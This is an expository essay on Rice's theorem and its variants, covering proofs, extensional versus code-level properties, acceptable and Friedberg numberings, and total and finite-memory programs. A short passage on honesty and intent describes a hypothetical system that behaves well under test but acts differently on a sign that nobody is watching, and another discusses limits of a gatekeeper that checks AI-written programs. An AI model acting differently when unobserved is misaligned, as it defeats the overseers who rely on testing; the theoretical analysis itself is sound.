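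Rice's original proof also relied on the largest set. His classes are classes of sets of outputs, and he first proved three facts about those with a semi-decidable index set:

- The class whose only member is the empty set is not one of them (Theorem 5).
- If such a class has any members, at least one of them is finite (Theorem 4).
- If such a class contains a finite set, it contains every recursively enumerable set that includes it (Theorem 6).

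To prove Theorem 6, Rice supposes that a class contains a finite set but omits some larger set that includes it. From any program n, he builds another that lists the finite set and then waits for n to produce an output. If n produces one, the new program lists the larger set too. The new program's set of outputs is therefore in the class exactly when n has no outputs. A semi-decision procedure for the class would give a semi-decision procedure for whether a program has no outputs, contradicting Theorem 5.

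Rice's theorem follows. If a nontrivial class were decidable, both the class and its complement would be non-empty and semi-decidable. Each would have a finite set as a member, and hence also the set of all natural numbers, since every finite set is a subset of it. This is a contradiction, because no set belongs to both a class and its complement. The proof needs no separate cases for whether the empty set is in the class.

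Rice also conjectured an exact description of the semi-decidable classes. For each class, a program can generate a list of finite sets, and a set belongs to the class if it contains all the elements of at least one set on the list. For "outputs 13 on some input", the list has a single entry, {13}. A finite number of outputs can therefore confirm that a program has a semi-decidable property. According to the University of Illinois notes, Robert McNaughton, John Myhill and Norman Shapiro independently completed the proof a few years later.

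### A proof from the recursion theorem

The other common proof of Rice's theorem constructs a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verifier's result. This proof does not refer to the halting problem.

Vassar College's lecture uses this method for voting machines. Suppose V returns 1 for correct voting machines and 0 for all other programs. The lecture's program works out the right election result and then runs V on its own source code. If V returns 1, the program reports the wrong result every time, and if V returns 0, it reports the right result every time, so V is wrong in either case.

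The only doubtful step is where the program obtains its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can compute its own text. It has to compute the text rather than quote it in full, because a full quotation would have to contain itself.

Let S be any nontrivial extensional set. Choose a program b in S and a program c outside it, and consider this program with two inputs:

```
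input e, x
me := fix(e, e)
if V(me) = 1:
    return run(c, x)
return run(b, x)
```

Recall that `fix(e, a)` returns the index of program e with its first input fixed at a. The program above has an index, say a. Fix its first input at a, and call the resulting program n, so that n = fix(a, a):

```
input x
e := a
me := fix(e, e)
if V(me) = 1:
    return run(c, x)
return run(b, x)
```

In the second line, a stands for the actual number. When n runs, it sets `me` to fix(a, a), which is n, so the program has computed its own index although its text contains only the number a.

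Suppose V decides S. If V(n) = 1, then n behaves like c on every input. Since c is not in S and S is extensional, n is not in S, so V is wrong. If V(n) = 0, then n behaves like b, so n is in S, and V is wrong again. Therefore no program decides S.

The recursion theorem is more general. If a program h halts on every index, there is an index n such that n and h(n) compute the same function. The proof replaces everything after the `me` line with `return run(h(me), x)`. Rice's theorem is the case where h returns c if V accepts its input and b if not. The lecture notes *Computability theory* prove the recursion theorem in one line of equations and call the proof "a piece of black magic". It is much less mysterious once one sees that fix(e, e) inside the program has the same value as the fix(a, a) that produced it.

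The self-referential proof works whether or not the nowhere-defined function has the property. Vassar College's lecture slides define a secure voting machine in two ways. In a code comment, the machine accepts *only* strings with more r's than d's, while in the proof it must accept *precisely* those strings. A program that accepts nothing is secure by the first definition but not by the second. A reduction from the halting problem would have to treat the two definitions differently, but the slides' self-referential program is a counterexample to any verifier for either one.

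### Where each hypothesis enters

The table shows where each proof uses the theorem's hypotheses. The line numbers refer to the reduction above, in the case where the nowhere-defined function lacks the property.

| Hypothesis | Reduction from HALT | Recursion theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property is extensional | Lines 5 and 6: t is in S if it computes the same function as b, and outside S if it computes the same function as `loop forever` | n is in S if it behaves as b, and outside S if it behaves as c |
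| Some program has the property | Line 3: b | b, which n runs if V(n) = 0 |
| Some program lacks the property | Line 2: `loop forever` | c, which n runs if V(n) = 1 |
| Programs can run other programs | Line 4: t runs e, then b | n runs V, then b or c |
| V always halts | Line 7: the decider for HALT always gets an answer | n always gets past its `if` line |
| V is always right | Line 7: V(t) = 1 exactly when t is in S | V(n) cannot match what n does |

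The University of Illinois notes divide the fourth hypothesis into two features of program encodings. An encoding is *modifiable* if an algorithm can edit programs, for instance to add a preliminary stage, and *executable* if a universal program can run any encoded program. The reduction uses the first feature to write t and the second to let t run e and b. Pasting the instructions of e and b directly into t would remove the need for an interpreter. But the proof still requires that t, with an arbitrary program inside it, be one of the programs that V has to classify.

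In the reduction, t contains no copy of V, whereas n has to run V in the recursion-theorem proof. That proof therefore requires V to be a program in the same language as the programs it checks, or in one that they can simulate. The reduction still relies on self-reference indirectly, because the usual proof that HALT is undecidable contains a program that runs the supposed halting decider.

To see this, start from V and construct the program D from that proof, using the halting decider in line 7:

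```
input x
if V(build(x, x)) = 1:
    loop forever
return 0
```

Let d be the index of D. V fails on the program build(d, d), which runs D on d and then behaves as b. If V returns 1 for this program, D loops on d, so build(d, d) halts on no input and lacks the property. If V returns 0, D halts on d, so build(d, d) behaves as b and has the property. Like n, build(d, d) runs V on its own index and then does the opposite of what V answers, with `loop forever` in place of c. Both proofs are constructive in the sense that, given V, b and c, one can write down a particular program on which V fails.

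If V sometimes runs forever, it may fail by giving no answer about n instead of a wrong one. If V(n) never halts, n never gets past its `if` line, so it computes the nowhere-defined function.

Replacing the last line of n with `loop forever` turns this into a proof that some properties are not semi-decidable. Suppose V semi-decides a property that the nowhere-defined function has. If V(n) = 1, then n behaves as c and lacks the property, so V accepts a non-member. If V never returns 1 for n, then n halts on no input and has the property, so V fails to accept a member. This proves Corollary C again, without using the halting problem.

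The recursion-theorem proof shows that no program decides the property, but it does not give a reduction, so it does not show that a verifier for the property would solve the halting problem. For sets in general, the second claim does not follow from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Post constructed semi-decidable sets that are undecidable even though K does not reduce to them. The Index Set Theorem rules this out for index sets, because either K or its complement reduces to every nontrivial one.

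The recursion-theorem proof has the advantage of not assuming that the halting problem is undecidable. Arbital's *Rice's theorem and the Halting problem* derives each result from the other. Its argument from Rice's theorem is the one given earlier, that halting on input 0 is undecidable and therefore HALT is too. This argument would be circular if the proof of Rice's theorem assumed that HALT is undecidable, but with the recursion-theorem proof it gives a second, independent proof of that result.

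## Properties of the function and properties of the code

Both proofs of Rice's theorem build a program that computes the same function as some chosen program b, and conclude that it shares b's property. That conclusion is correct only for extensional properties, the ones that programs computing the same function always share. Much of what people want to know about a program is not extensional, such as how fast it runs or whether it ever executes a certain line.

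### A test with two programs

To show that a property is not extensional, find two programs that compute the same function and differ in the property. One pair is enough. The programs REMAINDER and COUNTDOWN both return 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd ones. Here is REMAINDER:

```
input x
r := x mod 2
return 1 - r
```

And here is COUNTDOWN:

```
input x
y := x
while y > 1:
    y := y - 2
return 1 - y
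```

This pair rules out several properties at once:

| Property | REMAINDER | COUNTDOWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has fewer than four lines | Yes | No |
| Contains a `while` loop | No | Yes |
| Halts on every input within ten steps | Yes | No |
| Never stores a number above 1, apart from the input | Yes | No |

So code length, the presence of an instruction, running time and memory use are not extensional. Neither is the reason a program produces an output. A third program could look up the last decimal digit of x and return 1 if that digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. It returns 1 on 10 because 10 ends in 0, while REMAINDER returns 1 on 10 because dividing 10 by 2 leaves no remainder.

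Failing to find such a pair does not prove that a property is extensional, because a pair may exist that no one has found. A proof takes any two programs that compute the same function, assumes that one has the property, and shows that the other has it too. The lecture notes *17.11 Rice's Theorem* warn students against the common mistake of trying to prove that the two programs are equivalent, which the proof already assumes.

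A small change in wording can determine whether a property is extensional. "Sorts its input correctly" is extensional, but "sorts its input by merge sort" is not, because insertion sort produces the same lists.

### Undecidable properties that are not extensional

Rice's theorem does not apply to non-extensional properties, so showing whether one is decidable requires a separate argument. *Computability* (2025), lecture notes from the University of Padova, gives examples of both decidable and undecidable ones. An algorithm can decide whether a program has length at most 10 and whether it uses jumps, but not whether it contains dead code, which is code that no run reaches.

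Whether a program stays within a given time or memory limit on a single input is decidable. `run_for` decides "halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps". "On input 5, no variable ever exceeds 1,000" is also decidable, even though it sets no time limit. Suppose the program has 20 lines and three variables. While all the variables stay at or below 1,000, there are at most 20 × 1,001³, or about 20 billion, combinations of current line and variable values. A program that runs for more steps than that without halting or exceeding the limit must have repeated a state, so it will never exceed the limit.

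Now consider three questions about line 7 of a program:

- Does the program have a line 7? Counting the lines answers this.
- Does it execute line 7 on input 5 within 1,000 steps? Running it for 1,000 steps answers this.
- Does it ever execute line 7, on any input? No algorithm answers this for every program.

Ever executing line 7 is not an extensional property. The two-line program that reads x and returns 0 has no line 7, but adding five useless lines before the `return` gives a program for the same function that executes line 7 on every input. Undecidability therefore needs its own proof, by a reduction from the halting problem. To find out whether program 17 halts on input 4, write this program:

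```
1  input x
2  z := run(17, 4)
3  u := 0
4  u := 0
5  u := 0
6  u := 0
7  return 0
```

If program 17 halts on input 4, the simulation on line 2 finishes, and the program goes on to execute line 7 whatever x is. If program 17 does not halt on 4, the program never gets past line 2 on any input, so it never executes line 7. The same template works for any program and input, so a procedure that always determined correctly whether a program ever executes line 7 would decide HALT. (The call to `run` counts as one line here. To paste in the interpreter's whole text instead, put line 7 inside a loop, so that execution can come back to it after the simulation.)

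The reduction also shows that no procedure can eventually confirm every case in which line 7 is dead code, because the complement of HALT reduces to the set of those cases. A compiler that deletes only dead code will therefore miss some of it in some programs.

Most properties of programs are undecidable, whether or not they are extensional. Moyen and Simonsen (2017) point out in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* that every set of programs is a property, and that there are uncountably many such sets. There are only countably many programs that could decide them. Rice's theorem adds that the only decidable extensional properties are the two trivial ones.

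### Programs that act while they run

The function a program computes records only what the program returns. A program that sends messages or controls a machine may do its most important work before it returns, and it may never return at all. Suppose that the toy language has an instruction that opens a safe, and compare `loop forever` with this program:

```
input x
open_safe
loop forever
```

Two programs can both compute the nowhere-defined function even though only one of them opens the safe. "Never opens the safe" is therefore a property of the code, not of the function it computes, and Rice's theorem in its usual form does not apply to it.

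Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, repairs this by replacing "same function" with "same visible actions". The paper considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A program has three visible operations: BAD is a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe; PUB(a) publishes the value a; and RETURN(v) ends the run with answer v. Obs(p, n) is the possibly infinite sequence of BAD and PUB operations that program p performs on input n, followed by RETURN(v) if the run ends with answer v. Two programs are observationally equivalent if they have the same sequence on every input, and a rule is observation-invariant if it always treats equivalent programs alike. The observer cannot see internal steps or the clock, and cannot distinguish a program that has stopped without an answer from one that is still running.

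The property "never opens the safe" is observation-invariant. The sequence for `loop forever` is empty, while the sequence for the program above contains BAD, so the two programs are no longer equivalent.

The reduction from the halting problem works much as before, with the silent program, which runs forever and does nothing visible, in place of the nowhere-defined function. Suppose a rule permits some programs and forbids others. Choose a program q on the other side of the rule from the silent program. Given e and w, build a program that silently simulates e on w and then behaves as q. If e never halts on w, this program is observationally equivalent to the silent program. If e does halt, it is equivalent to q. For the safe, with program 17 and input 4 again, the construction gives:

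```
input x
z := run(17, 4)
open_safe
loop forever
```

This program never returns anything, so it computes the nowhere-defined function whether or not program 17 halts on 4. But it opens the safe exactly when program 17 halts on 4, so a perfect checker for safe-opening would decide the halting problem.

The simulation has to be silent, so if program 17 contains `open_safe`, the interpreter must step over that instruction without carrying it out. Pérez-Acle explicitly assumes that a program can run a copy of another program without letting the copy's operations reach the outside world. A language in which every simulated action took real effect would not satisfy this assumption.

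It follows that no procedure can eventually confirm all and only the programs on the silent program's side of the rule. For the rule against opening the safe, the silent program is on the permitted side, so watching a program can expose a violation but no method confirms every safe program. A rule that every input must eventually get an answer puts the silent program on the forbidden side, and then it is the violations that no method can always confirm. (By a separate reduction, Pérez-Acle shows that no method can always confirm compliance with this rule either.)

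Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. The silent program complies, so the general reduction shows that compliance is not semi-decidable. For leaks, take a program that publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but simulates program 17 on input 4 before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. If the simulation finishes, the program publishes 0 in both cases. Otherwise, it publishes nothing when the secret is 1. It therefore leaks exactly when program 17 never halts on input 4, so leaks are not semi-decidable either.

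The results depend on excluding running time from the definition of visible behaviour. If the observer could count steps, "answers input 5 within 1,000 steps" would be a property of visible behaviour, and it is decidable. The proof would fail because the constructed program starts behaving as q only after the simulation, and the observer would notice the delay. Pérez-Acle notes that the confidentiality results hold only for observers who ignore timing. A program that always publishes the same value but waits an hour longer when the secret is 1 satisfies the rule as stated, although anyone who timed it could learn the secret.

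### Versions of the theorem for running time and other properties of code

Taking visible actions into account is one way to count fewer programs as "the same". Moyen and Simonsen describe the general pattern with equivalence relations. If all programs are sorted into boxes, with two programs in the same box exactly when they compute the same function, then an extensional property is a collection of whole boxes. By Rice's theorem, the only decidable collections of whole boxes are the empty one and the one containing every box.

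The theorem may not hold for smaller boxes. It fails if every program has its own box, because every set of programs, including the decidable ones, is then a collection of whole boxes. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* describes three increasingly strict standards for treating programs as the same. Work on program correctness requires only that an observer cannot tell them apart. Complexity theory also requires them to use similar resources. The strictest standard requires them to have the same text, and it applies to some computer viruses, which look only for patterns in the code they infect. Theorems about properties finer than the function are called "intensional", with an s, a term unrelated to intentions.

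*The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) defines a complexity clique as a set of programs that, whenever it contains one program, also contains every other program that computes the same function and has similar complexity, for example a running time that grows at the same rate. Under weak assumptions about complexity, Asperti proved that every decidable complexity clique is trivial and that every semi-decidable one is extensional. The result relies partly on an interpreter that preserves the growth rate of the programs it runs. According to *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021), Turing machines with a single tape have such an interpreter, while machines with several tapes seem not to.

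"Halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps" is not a counterexample, because it is not a complexity clique. Adding a fixed delay of 1,000 steps can change the answer without affecting how fast the running time grows.

Having a polynomial running time, on the other hand, is a nontrivial complexity clique, so it is undecidable. It is not extensional, since `return 0` has very slow equivalents, so by Asperti's other result it is not semi-decidable either. A direct reduction makes this less mysterious. Here it is in outline:

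```
input x
spend x steps simulating program 17 on input 4
if the simulation has not finished:
    return 0
count to 2^x
return 0
```

This program returns 0 on every input, so the function it computes doesn't depend on what program 17 does. Its running time, however, depends on whether program 17 halts on 4. The running time grows in proportion to x if program 17 never halts on 4, and exponentially from some x onwards if it does.

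In later work, Moyen and Simonsen changed a different part of the hypothesis. As Baldan and colleagues restate the result, a property is undecidable if it holds for every program in at least one box and for no program in at least one other, however it splits the remaining boxes. When each box contains all the programs that compute one function, the proof from the recursion theorem already establishes this. Its self-referential program behaves like c if the verifier returns yes and like b if it returns no, so the proof requires only that every program equivalent to b has the property and no program equivalent to c has it.

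The more general theorem applies to K, the set of programs that halt on their own index, even though K is not extensional. It applies because K contains every program for the constant function 1 and no program for the nowhere-defined function.

For other kinds of boxes, Moyen and Simonsen assume an "intricated switching family", which provides a computable translation from numbers to programs for any two programs a and b. Some numbers translate to programs in a's box and others to programs in b's box, and no decidable set contains all of the first group and none of the second. Baldan and colleagues proved that the theorem holds for a way of sorting programs exactly when such a family exists for it.

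Even the weakened hypothesis does not cover "ever executes line 7" if each box contains the programs that compute one function, because the property splits every box. Each box has a program that executes line 7, because one can add useless lines, and a program that doesn't, because one can put line 7 under an `if` whose condition is always false.

The theorem of Baldan and colleagues allows much more freedom in grouping programs into classes. An abstract semantics assigns each program a description, such as its running time on each input, and programs belong to the same class if a chosen rule counts their descriptions as equivalent. The theorem assumes that an algorithm can fix some of a program's inputs, including inputs that another program computes, in a way that respects the descriptions. It also assumes that some interpreter preserves the description of every program it runs. Under these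 assumptions, a property is undecidable if every program in one class has it and no program in another class does.

One of their examples is the set of programs that sort a list in time proportional to n log n, where n is the size of the input. Merge sort belongs to this set, and so does every program with the same outputs and growth rate. Insertion sort takes time proportional to n², so neither it nor any program with the same outputs and growth rate belongs to the set. The set is therefore undecidable. It is also undecidable whether a program's running time grows no faster than n log n, regardless of what the program computes.

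The assumptions exclude some descriptions, such as the number of different variables a program uses during a run. The assumption about fixing inputs implies that some program's description is equivalent to the function that is undefined everywhere, but this count is always defined.

A second version of their theorem replaces the interpreter with a requirement about branching and applies to particular points in a program. The programs are flow charts that can set a variable to zero, copy a variable, copy it and add one, and test whether two values are equal. For any nontrivial condition on the variables' values at a given point, no algorithm can decide whether the condition holds there for all inputs. It follows that detecting dead code is undecidable, so a general theorem does cover the question about line 7.

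Baldan and colleagues also apply their result to sound verifiers, which never certify a program that lacks the property. Suppose a sound verifier for the property "returns 0 on some input" always halts. It must refuse to certify any program that computes the constant function 1. The set of programs it refuses is decidable and contains that entire box, so it must contain at least one program from every box. The verifier therefore refuses at least one program for each function that returns 0 somewhere, and a refusal alone gives no information about which function the program computes.

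### Honesty, intent and equal outputs

If safety depended only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs, every safety property would be extensional. "Never outputs 13" is a property of that kind. Honesty is a harder case. Suppose that a system is honest if it reports what it believes, and compare two programs that report whether x is even. FRANK is:

```
input x
belief := 1 - (x mod 2)
return belief
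```

CONTRARY is:

```
input x
belief := x mod 2
return 1 - belief
```

FRANK and CONTRARY both return 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd ones, but FRANK returns the value of `belief` and CONTRARY returns the opposite. If `belief` records what the program takes to be true, then CONTRARY is mistaken about every number and misreports its belief every time, and the two errors cancel out. Similarly, a person who tries to misdirect a visitor but is wrong about the route may give perfect directions. By this definition, honesty fails the two-program test, and so does intent if it depends on what goes on inside the system.

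A defender of the input-output view can reply that `belief` is only a label. If the variable is renamed `is_odd`, CONTRARY becomes an ordinary program that works out whether x is odd and correctly reports whether it is even. If a state counts as a belief because of its role in producing behaviour, FRANK and CONTRARY may not differ in honesty at all. The defender can also point out that two systems with the same outputs on all inputs treat everyone identically in every situation. A system that behaves well under test but plans to do harm later computes a different function from a trustworthy system, because some input, perhaps a sign that nobody is watching, makes it act differently. Much of what people fear from bad intent is therefore extensional, even if no finite set of tests would reveal it.

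This reply is convincing for a system that stays the same, but people change systems. Suppose a programmer replaces the second line of both programs with `belief := even(x)`, where `even` is a reliable test that returns 1 on even numbers. FRANK still gives the right answer on every input, but CONTRARY now gives the wrong one on every input. No one could have predicted this from the original programs' outputs. The danger does lie in the new program's function, but "safe to repair" is then not an extensional property of the original program. Timing causes a similar difficulty, since a program can reveal a secret through its delays while its outputs stay the same. If we count delays as outputs, some nontrivial properties of the "output" are decidable, as with the observer who has a clock.

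So the claim that safety is purely a matter of input and output holds for many properties of a fixed system, but it is false in general. Anyone who applies Rice's theorem to honesty or intent has to define them in terms of outputs or use a different argument. Such arguments are often available. The following program returns the opposite of `belief` exactly when program 17 halts on input 4:

```
input x
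z := run(17, 4)
belief := 1 - (x mod 2)
return 1 - belief
```

No algorithm can therefore decide, for every program, whether it ever returns the opposite of `belief`. An algorithm can easily check the stricter condition that every `return` line in the text reads `return belief`. A program that meets this condition cannot misreport the variable, but the check also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose only offending `return` never runs.

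## Nontriviality and the class of programs

Rice's theorem applies to extensional properties that are also nontrivial, and whether a property is nontrivial depends on which programs one considers. "Halts on every input" is nontrivial in the toy language, because `return 0` has the property and HALF lacks it. If we replace `while` with `repeat n times`, where the number of repetitions is fixed when the loop starts, every program in the new language halts on every input. The property is then trivial, and a verifier can answer yes without reading the program.

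A property can also become decidable on a smaller class of programs while remaining nontrivial. Pérez-Acle considers programs with only two instructions, which load a number k and return it. Some return 17 and others do not, so the property of returning 17 is nontrivial, but an algorithm can decide it by reading k.

If a property is undecidable for a small class of programs, it is also undecidable for every class that contains the small one, because a verifier that is right about every program in the larger class is also right about every program in the smaller one. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2006) uses this fact to carry results from a restricted language over to a general one. Rice's theorem does not carry over from a general language to a restricted one. Its proof builds a program that first simulates an arbitrary program e, and a restricted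 class may not contain such a program.

### Acceptable numberings

Even a language that can compute every partial computable function may escape the theorem. The theorem holds if programs can be translated into the language and back. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state the condition as follows. Let α_e be the function that program e computes in the other language. The coding α is an acceptable numbering if there are two programs f and g that always halt, such that for every e

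α_e = φ_{f(e)} and φ_e = α_{g(e)}.

So f translates the other language into the toy language, and g translates the toy language into the other one.

Rice's theorem for α follows from the theorem for the toy language. Suppose that V decides a nontrivial extensional set P of α-programs. Computing g(e) and running V on the result then decides the set of toy programs e for which g(e) is in P. This set is extensional, because g turns two programs for the same function into two α-programs for that function, and P contains both or neither. It is also nontrivial, because every α-program has an equivalent in the toy language. By Rice's theorem for the toy language, no such set is decidable, so V cannot exist. The procedure for toy programs runs g but never f, so the argument would work even if f were not computable.

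Checking a language for certain features is often easier than writing two translators. According to *Computability in partial combinatory algebras* (2019), the logician Hartley Rogers showed that a numbering is acceptable exactly when it has an interpreter and a computable way to build fixed inputs into a program. The lecture slides *Elementary Recursive Function Theory* replace the second requirement with a program that takes two programs and returns one that runs them in sequence. Ordinary programming languages meet all these conditions if one ignores memory limits.

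Dantsin and Wolpert use the theorem to prove that every nontrivial extensional property of recurrent neural networks is undecidable, including robustness to small changes in the input. Their networks are register machines with added instructions for vector addition, matrix multiplication and a nonlinear function. There are infinitely many registers, and each can hold any natural number. The four ordinary register instructions can already compute every partial computable function, so the undecidability does not come from the neural operations. A network of fixed size and fixed numerical precision has finitely many states, and the proof does not cover it. (Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete idealise in similar ways.)

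### Why an interpreter is not enough

Suppose that every program in a new language must begin with a header that specifies what happens on input 0. The header is either `on 0: return v`, for some number v, or `on 0: loop forever`. An ordinary toy program follows and handles all other inputs. For example:

```
on 0: return 5
otherwise:
    input x
    return run(17, x)
```

Every partial computable function has a program in this language, and an interpreter for the language is easy to write. But "halts on input 0" is decidable by reading the header. Since this property is extensional and nontrivial, Rice's theorem fails for this language.

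The language has no translator g, because translating a toy program into it requires writing the correct header, and that requires finding out whether the toy program halts on input 0. The proof of Rice's theorem fails for this language for the same reason. The program that simulates e on w and then behaves as b also needs a header, and writing it requires knowing whether e halts on w. The question is easy for the verifier because the programmer has to answer it first to write the header.

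### Friedberg numberings

In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a numbering with an interpreter in which every partial computable function has exactly one index. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) presents his theorem as a game. Two players fill in infinite tables, cell by cell, and may leave cells empty forever. The second player wins if every row of the first player's table appears in the second player's table and no two rows of that table are the same. If the first table lists all the partial computable functions, one per row with repetitions, a computable winning strategy for the second player produces a list without repetitions.

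In a Friedberg numbering, two different indices never compute the same function, so every set of indices is extensional. "Has an even index" is therefore a nontrivial extensional property, and it is decidable. "Computes the squaring function" is also decidable, because only one index has that property and a program can compare its input with that number.

*Elementary Recursive Function Theory* proves that the halting problem is undecidable in every numbering of the partial computable functions, acceptable or not, because the diagonal argument requires only that the function it constructs have an index. The set K of programs that halt on their own index is therefore undecidable in a Friedberg numbering, where it is also extensional. So some nontrivial extensional properties are decidable in such a numbering and others are not.

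Friedberg numberings are not acceptable, because in an acceptable numbering padding gives every function infinitely many indices. Moelius (2012), in *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems*, compares numberings by whether an algorithm can translate one into another. Acceptable numberings are at the top of this ordering, since every other numbering translates into them, and Friedberg numberings are among those at the bottom. Moelius also proves, as logicians already knew informally, that a numbering is intertranslatable with a Friedberg numbering exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two of its programs compute the same function, which no algorithm can do for ordinary programs.

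A Friedberg numbering therefore does not help someone verify an ordinary program, because they would first have to find the program's Friedberg index, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

### Programs that always halt

Programs in the language with `repeat` instead of `while` compute the primitive recursive functions. We can decide whether such a program returns 1 on input 0 by running it on 0 and checking the output. This property is extensional, and some programs in the language have it while others do not. For this reason, Matos describes Rice's theorem as false for primitive recursive functions.

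Guaranteed halting does not make every question decidable, however. Consider whether a program returns 0 on *every* input. To find out whether program 17 halts on input 4, write:

```
input n
if run_for(17, 4, n) reports a halt:
    return 1
return 0
```

This program always halts and needs only `repeat` loops, because `run_for` is primitive recursive. It returns 0 on every input if program 17 never halts on 4. Otherwise, it returns 1 from some input onwards. A verifier for "returns 0 on every input" would therefore decide the halting problem, even if it were correct only on programs of this form.

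Pérez-Acle uses the same construction to show that the difficulty remains even when programs are guaranteed to halt. This result matters for proposals to build AI systems only from machines that halt, because the guarantee lets us answer questions about a particular run but not about all inputs at once.

Matos classifies many questions about primitive recursive functions by the quantifiers needed to state them. Whether f(x) = 0 for every x is a Π₁ question, which is one of the form "does a decidable condition hold for all x?" Matos proves that it is Π₁-complete, meaning that every other Π₁ question reduces to it. An algorithm can confirm a "no" by finding an x where f(x) is not 0, but no algorithm can confirm every "yes".

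The property "never gives the same output twice" is also Π₁-complete. A small change to the program above shows why it is undecidable. The new program returns n on input n, unless program 17 halts on 4 in exactly n steps, in which case it returns 0. If we count steps from 1, the new program repeats an output, namely 0, exactly when program 17 halts on 4.

"Every number is an output" is harder still. It is a Π₂ question, meaning one of the form "for every y there is an x", and Matos proves that it is complete for such questions. The proof uses a list of all pairs of an input x and a number of steps t. For any program e, let f(n) be the number of pairs among the first n for which e halts on x at exactly step t. This count starts at 0 and never rises by more than 1 at a time, so it reaches every number exactly when e halts on infinitely many inputs. No algorithm can confirm all the "yes" answers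 to that question, or all the "no" answers.

The next table uses Matos's results to compare the restricted language with a general one. Each entry gives the answers that an algorithm can always confirm.

| Question about f | Primitive recursive programs | All programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is f(0) = 0? | Both | Yes only |
| Is f defined on every input? | Both (always yes) | Neither |
| Is f(x) = 0 for some x? | Yes only | Yes only |
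| Is f(x) = 0 for every x? | No only | Neither |
| Do two programs compute the same function? | No only | Neither |
| Does f never repeat an output? | No only | No only |
| Is every number an output of f? | Neither | Neither |

Restricting the language helps most with the questions whose difficulty came from programs that might not halt.

### Rice's own theorem about total functions

Rice ended his paper with a theorem about total functions, Theorem 8, which states that no nontrivial class is decidable even under what he calls the weak definition of decidability. Under this definition, a tester must be right about every program that computes a total function, but it may answer wrongly or run forever on other programs. At first sight, the theorem contradicts the fact that "f(0) = 1" is decidable for total programs.

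The two results are consistent because Rice's classes are classes of sets of outputs. If one function returns 1 on input 0 and 0 on everything else, and another returns 0 on input 0 and 1 on everything else, both have the set of outputs {0, 1}, but only the first satisfies f(0) = 1. So "f(0) = 1" is not a property of the set of outputs, and Theorem 8 does not apply to it. Theorem 8 does apply to "returns 0 on every input", because this means that the set of outputs is {0}.

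The proof turns partial programs into total ones. Let p be a program with at least one output. A new program q first runs p on all inputs in parallel until it finds some output v. It then decodes its own input n as a pair (x, t) and simulates p on x for t steps. If p halts within t steps, q returns p's output, and otherwise it returns v. So q halts on every input and has the same set of outputs as p.

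Suppose that V is a tester of the weak kind for a class A. Given any program p, we wait until it produces an output, then build q and run V on q. This procedure semi-decides whether p's set of outputs is a nonempty member of A. Swapping V's answers gives a similar procedure for the nonempty sets outside A. If there are nonempty sets both inside and outside A, then, as in Rice's proof of his main theorem, the set of all natural numbers must be both inside and outside A, which is impossible.

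The last step requires one nonempty set in the class and another outside it, and Rice's wording of the theorem omits this condition. Let A be the class whose only member is the empty set. A is nontrivial by Rice's definition, since it has one member and lacks all other sets. But a total function has at least one output, so its set of outputs is never in A, and a tester that always answers no is right about every total program. Theorem 8 is correct if "nontrivial" means that some nonempty sets belong to the class and others do not. The exception again comes from judging nontriviality over the wrong class, here all recursively enumerable sets instead of only those that total programs can produce.

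Rice adds that the result holds for primitive recursive functions, citing a construction by the logician J. Barkley Rosser that turns any total program into a primitive recursive one with the same set of outputs. One way is to run the total program on input 0 in advance and write its output into the new program as v, so that the new program needs no unlimited search.

### What else is decidable about total functions

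A program can decide whether f(0) = 1 by computing one output, and it can decide any other property that a fixed number of outputs settles in the same way. Hoyrup (2018), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that some other properties are decidable too. This holds for every class of total functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … for which one program can compute f_i(n) from i and n. The primitive recursive functions form such a class, and so do the functions computable in polynomial time.

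A function f has one of the extra properties if, for every n, some program with index at most n gives the same outputs as f on the inputs 0 to n − 1. We can decide this with finitely many checks. Suppose we know that f has index 50. Program 50 then meets the condition for every n from 50 up. For each n from 0 to 49, we can run programs 0 to n on the first n inputs and compare their outputs with those of program 50. All of these programs halt, so the procedure always finishes.

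For the primitive recursive functions, someone who saw only the outputs of f could never confirm this property. After any n outputs, the programs with index at most n + 1 allow at most n + 2 values for the next output. Any other value would violate the property, and some primitive recursive function produces the same n outputs followed by that value.

Hoyrup calls such functions anticomplex. The general definition replaces "index at most n" with "index at most h(n)", where h is any nondecreasing, unbounded computable function. His theorem uses two kinds of condition on a function f, that it begins with a particular finite list of outputs and that it is anticomplex for a particular h. A property is semi-decidable exactly when a program can list pairs of such conditions so that f has the property if and only if it satisfies both conditions in at least one pair. A property is decidable exactly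 when both it and its negation can be described in this way.

A verifier can use the code of such a program to compute any output of f, and the program's index gives an upper limit on the smallest index of f. Hoyrup proves that every semi-decidable property is semi-decidable from these two pieces of information alone. The extra properties depend on the order in which the language lists its programs, so they are of little use for ordinary verification. The useful decidable properties in his theorem are mostly those that a finite number of outputs can settle.

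### Finite memory

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, and this also changes the class of programs. If a program's variables and its current line together take up m bits, the program has at most 2^m configurations. If its input is fixed and nothing else affects the run, running it for 2^m steps decides whether it halts, because a program that is still running by then has repeated a configuration.

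For example, let x be an 8-bit variable, which holds a number from 0 to 255, in this program:

```
input x
while x ≠ 0:
    x := (x + 6) mod 256
return x
```

The program has four lines, so two bits are enough to record the current one. With x, that makes 10 bits, or at most 1,024 configurations. On input 4, x reaches 0 after 42 rounds and the program halts. On input 5, x is always odd, so it never reaches 0. After 128 rounds x is 5 again, and the program has returned to an earlier configuration. A checker can run the program for 1,024 steps and conclude that it will never halt if it is still running then, without using any facts about odd numbers. There are only 256 inputs, so the checker can also decide whether the program halts on all of them in at most 262,144 steps.

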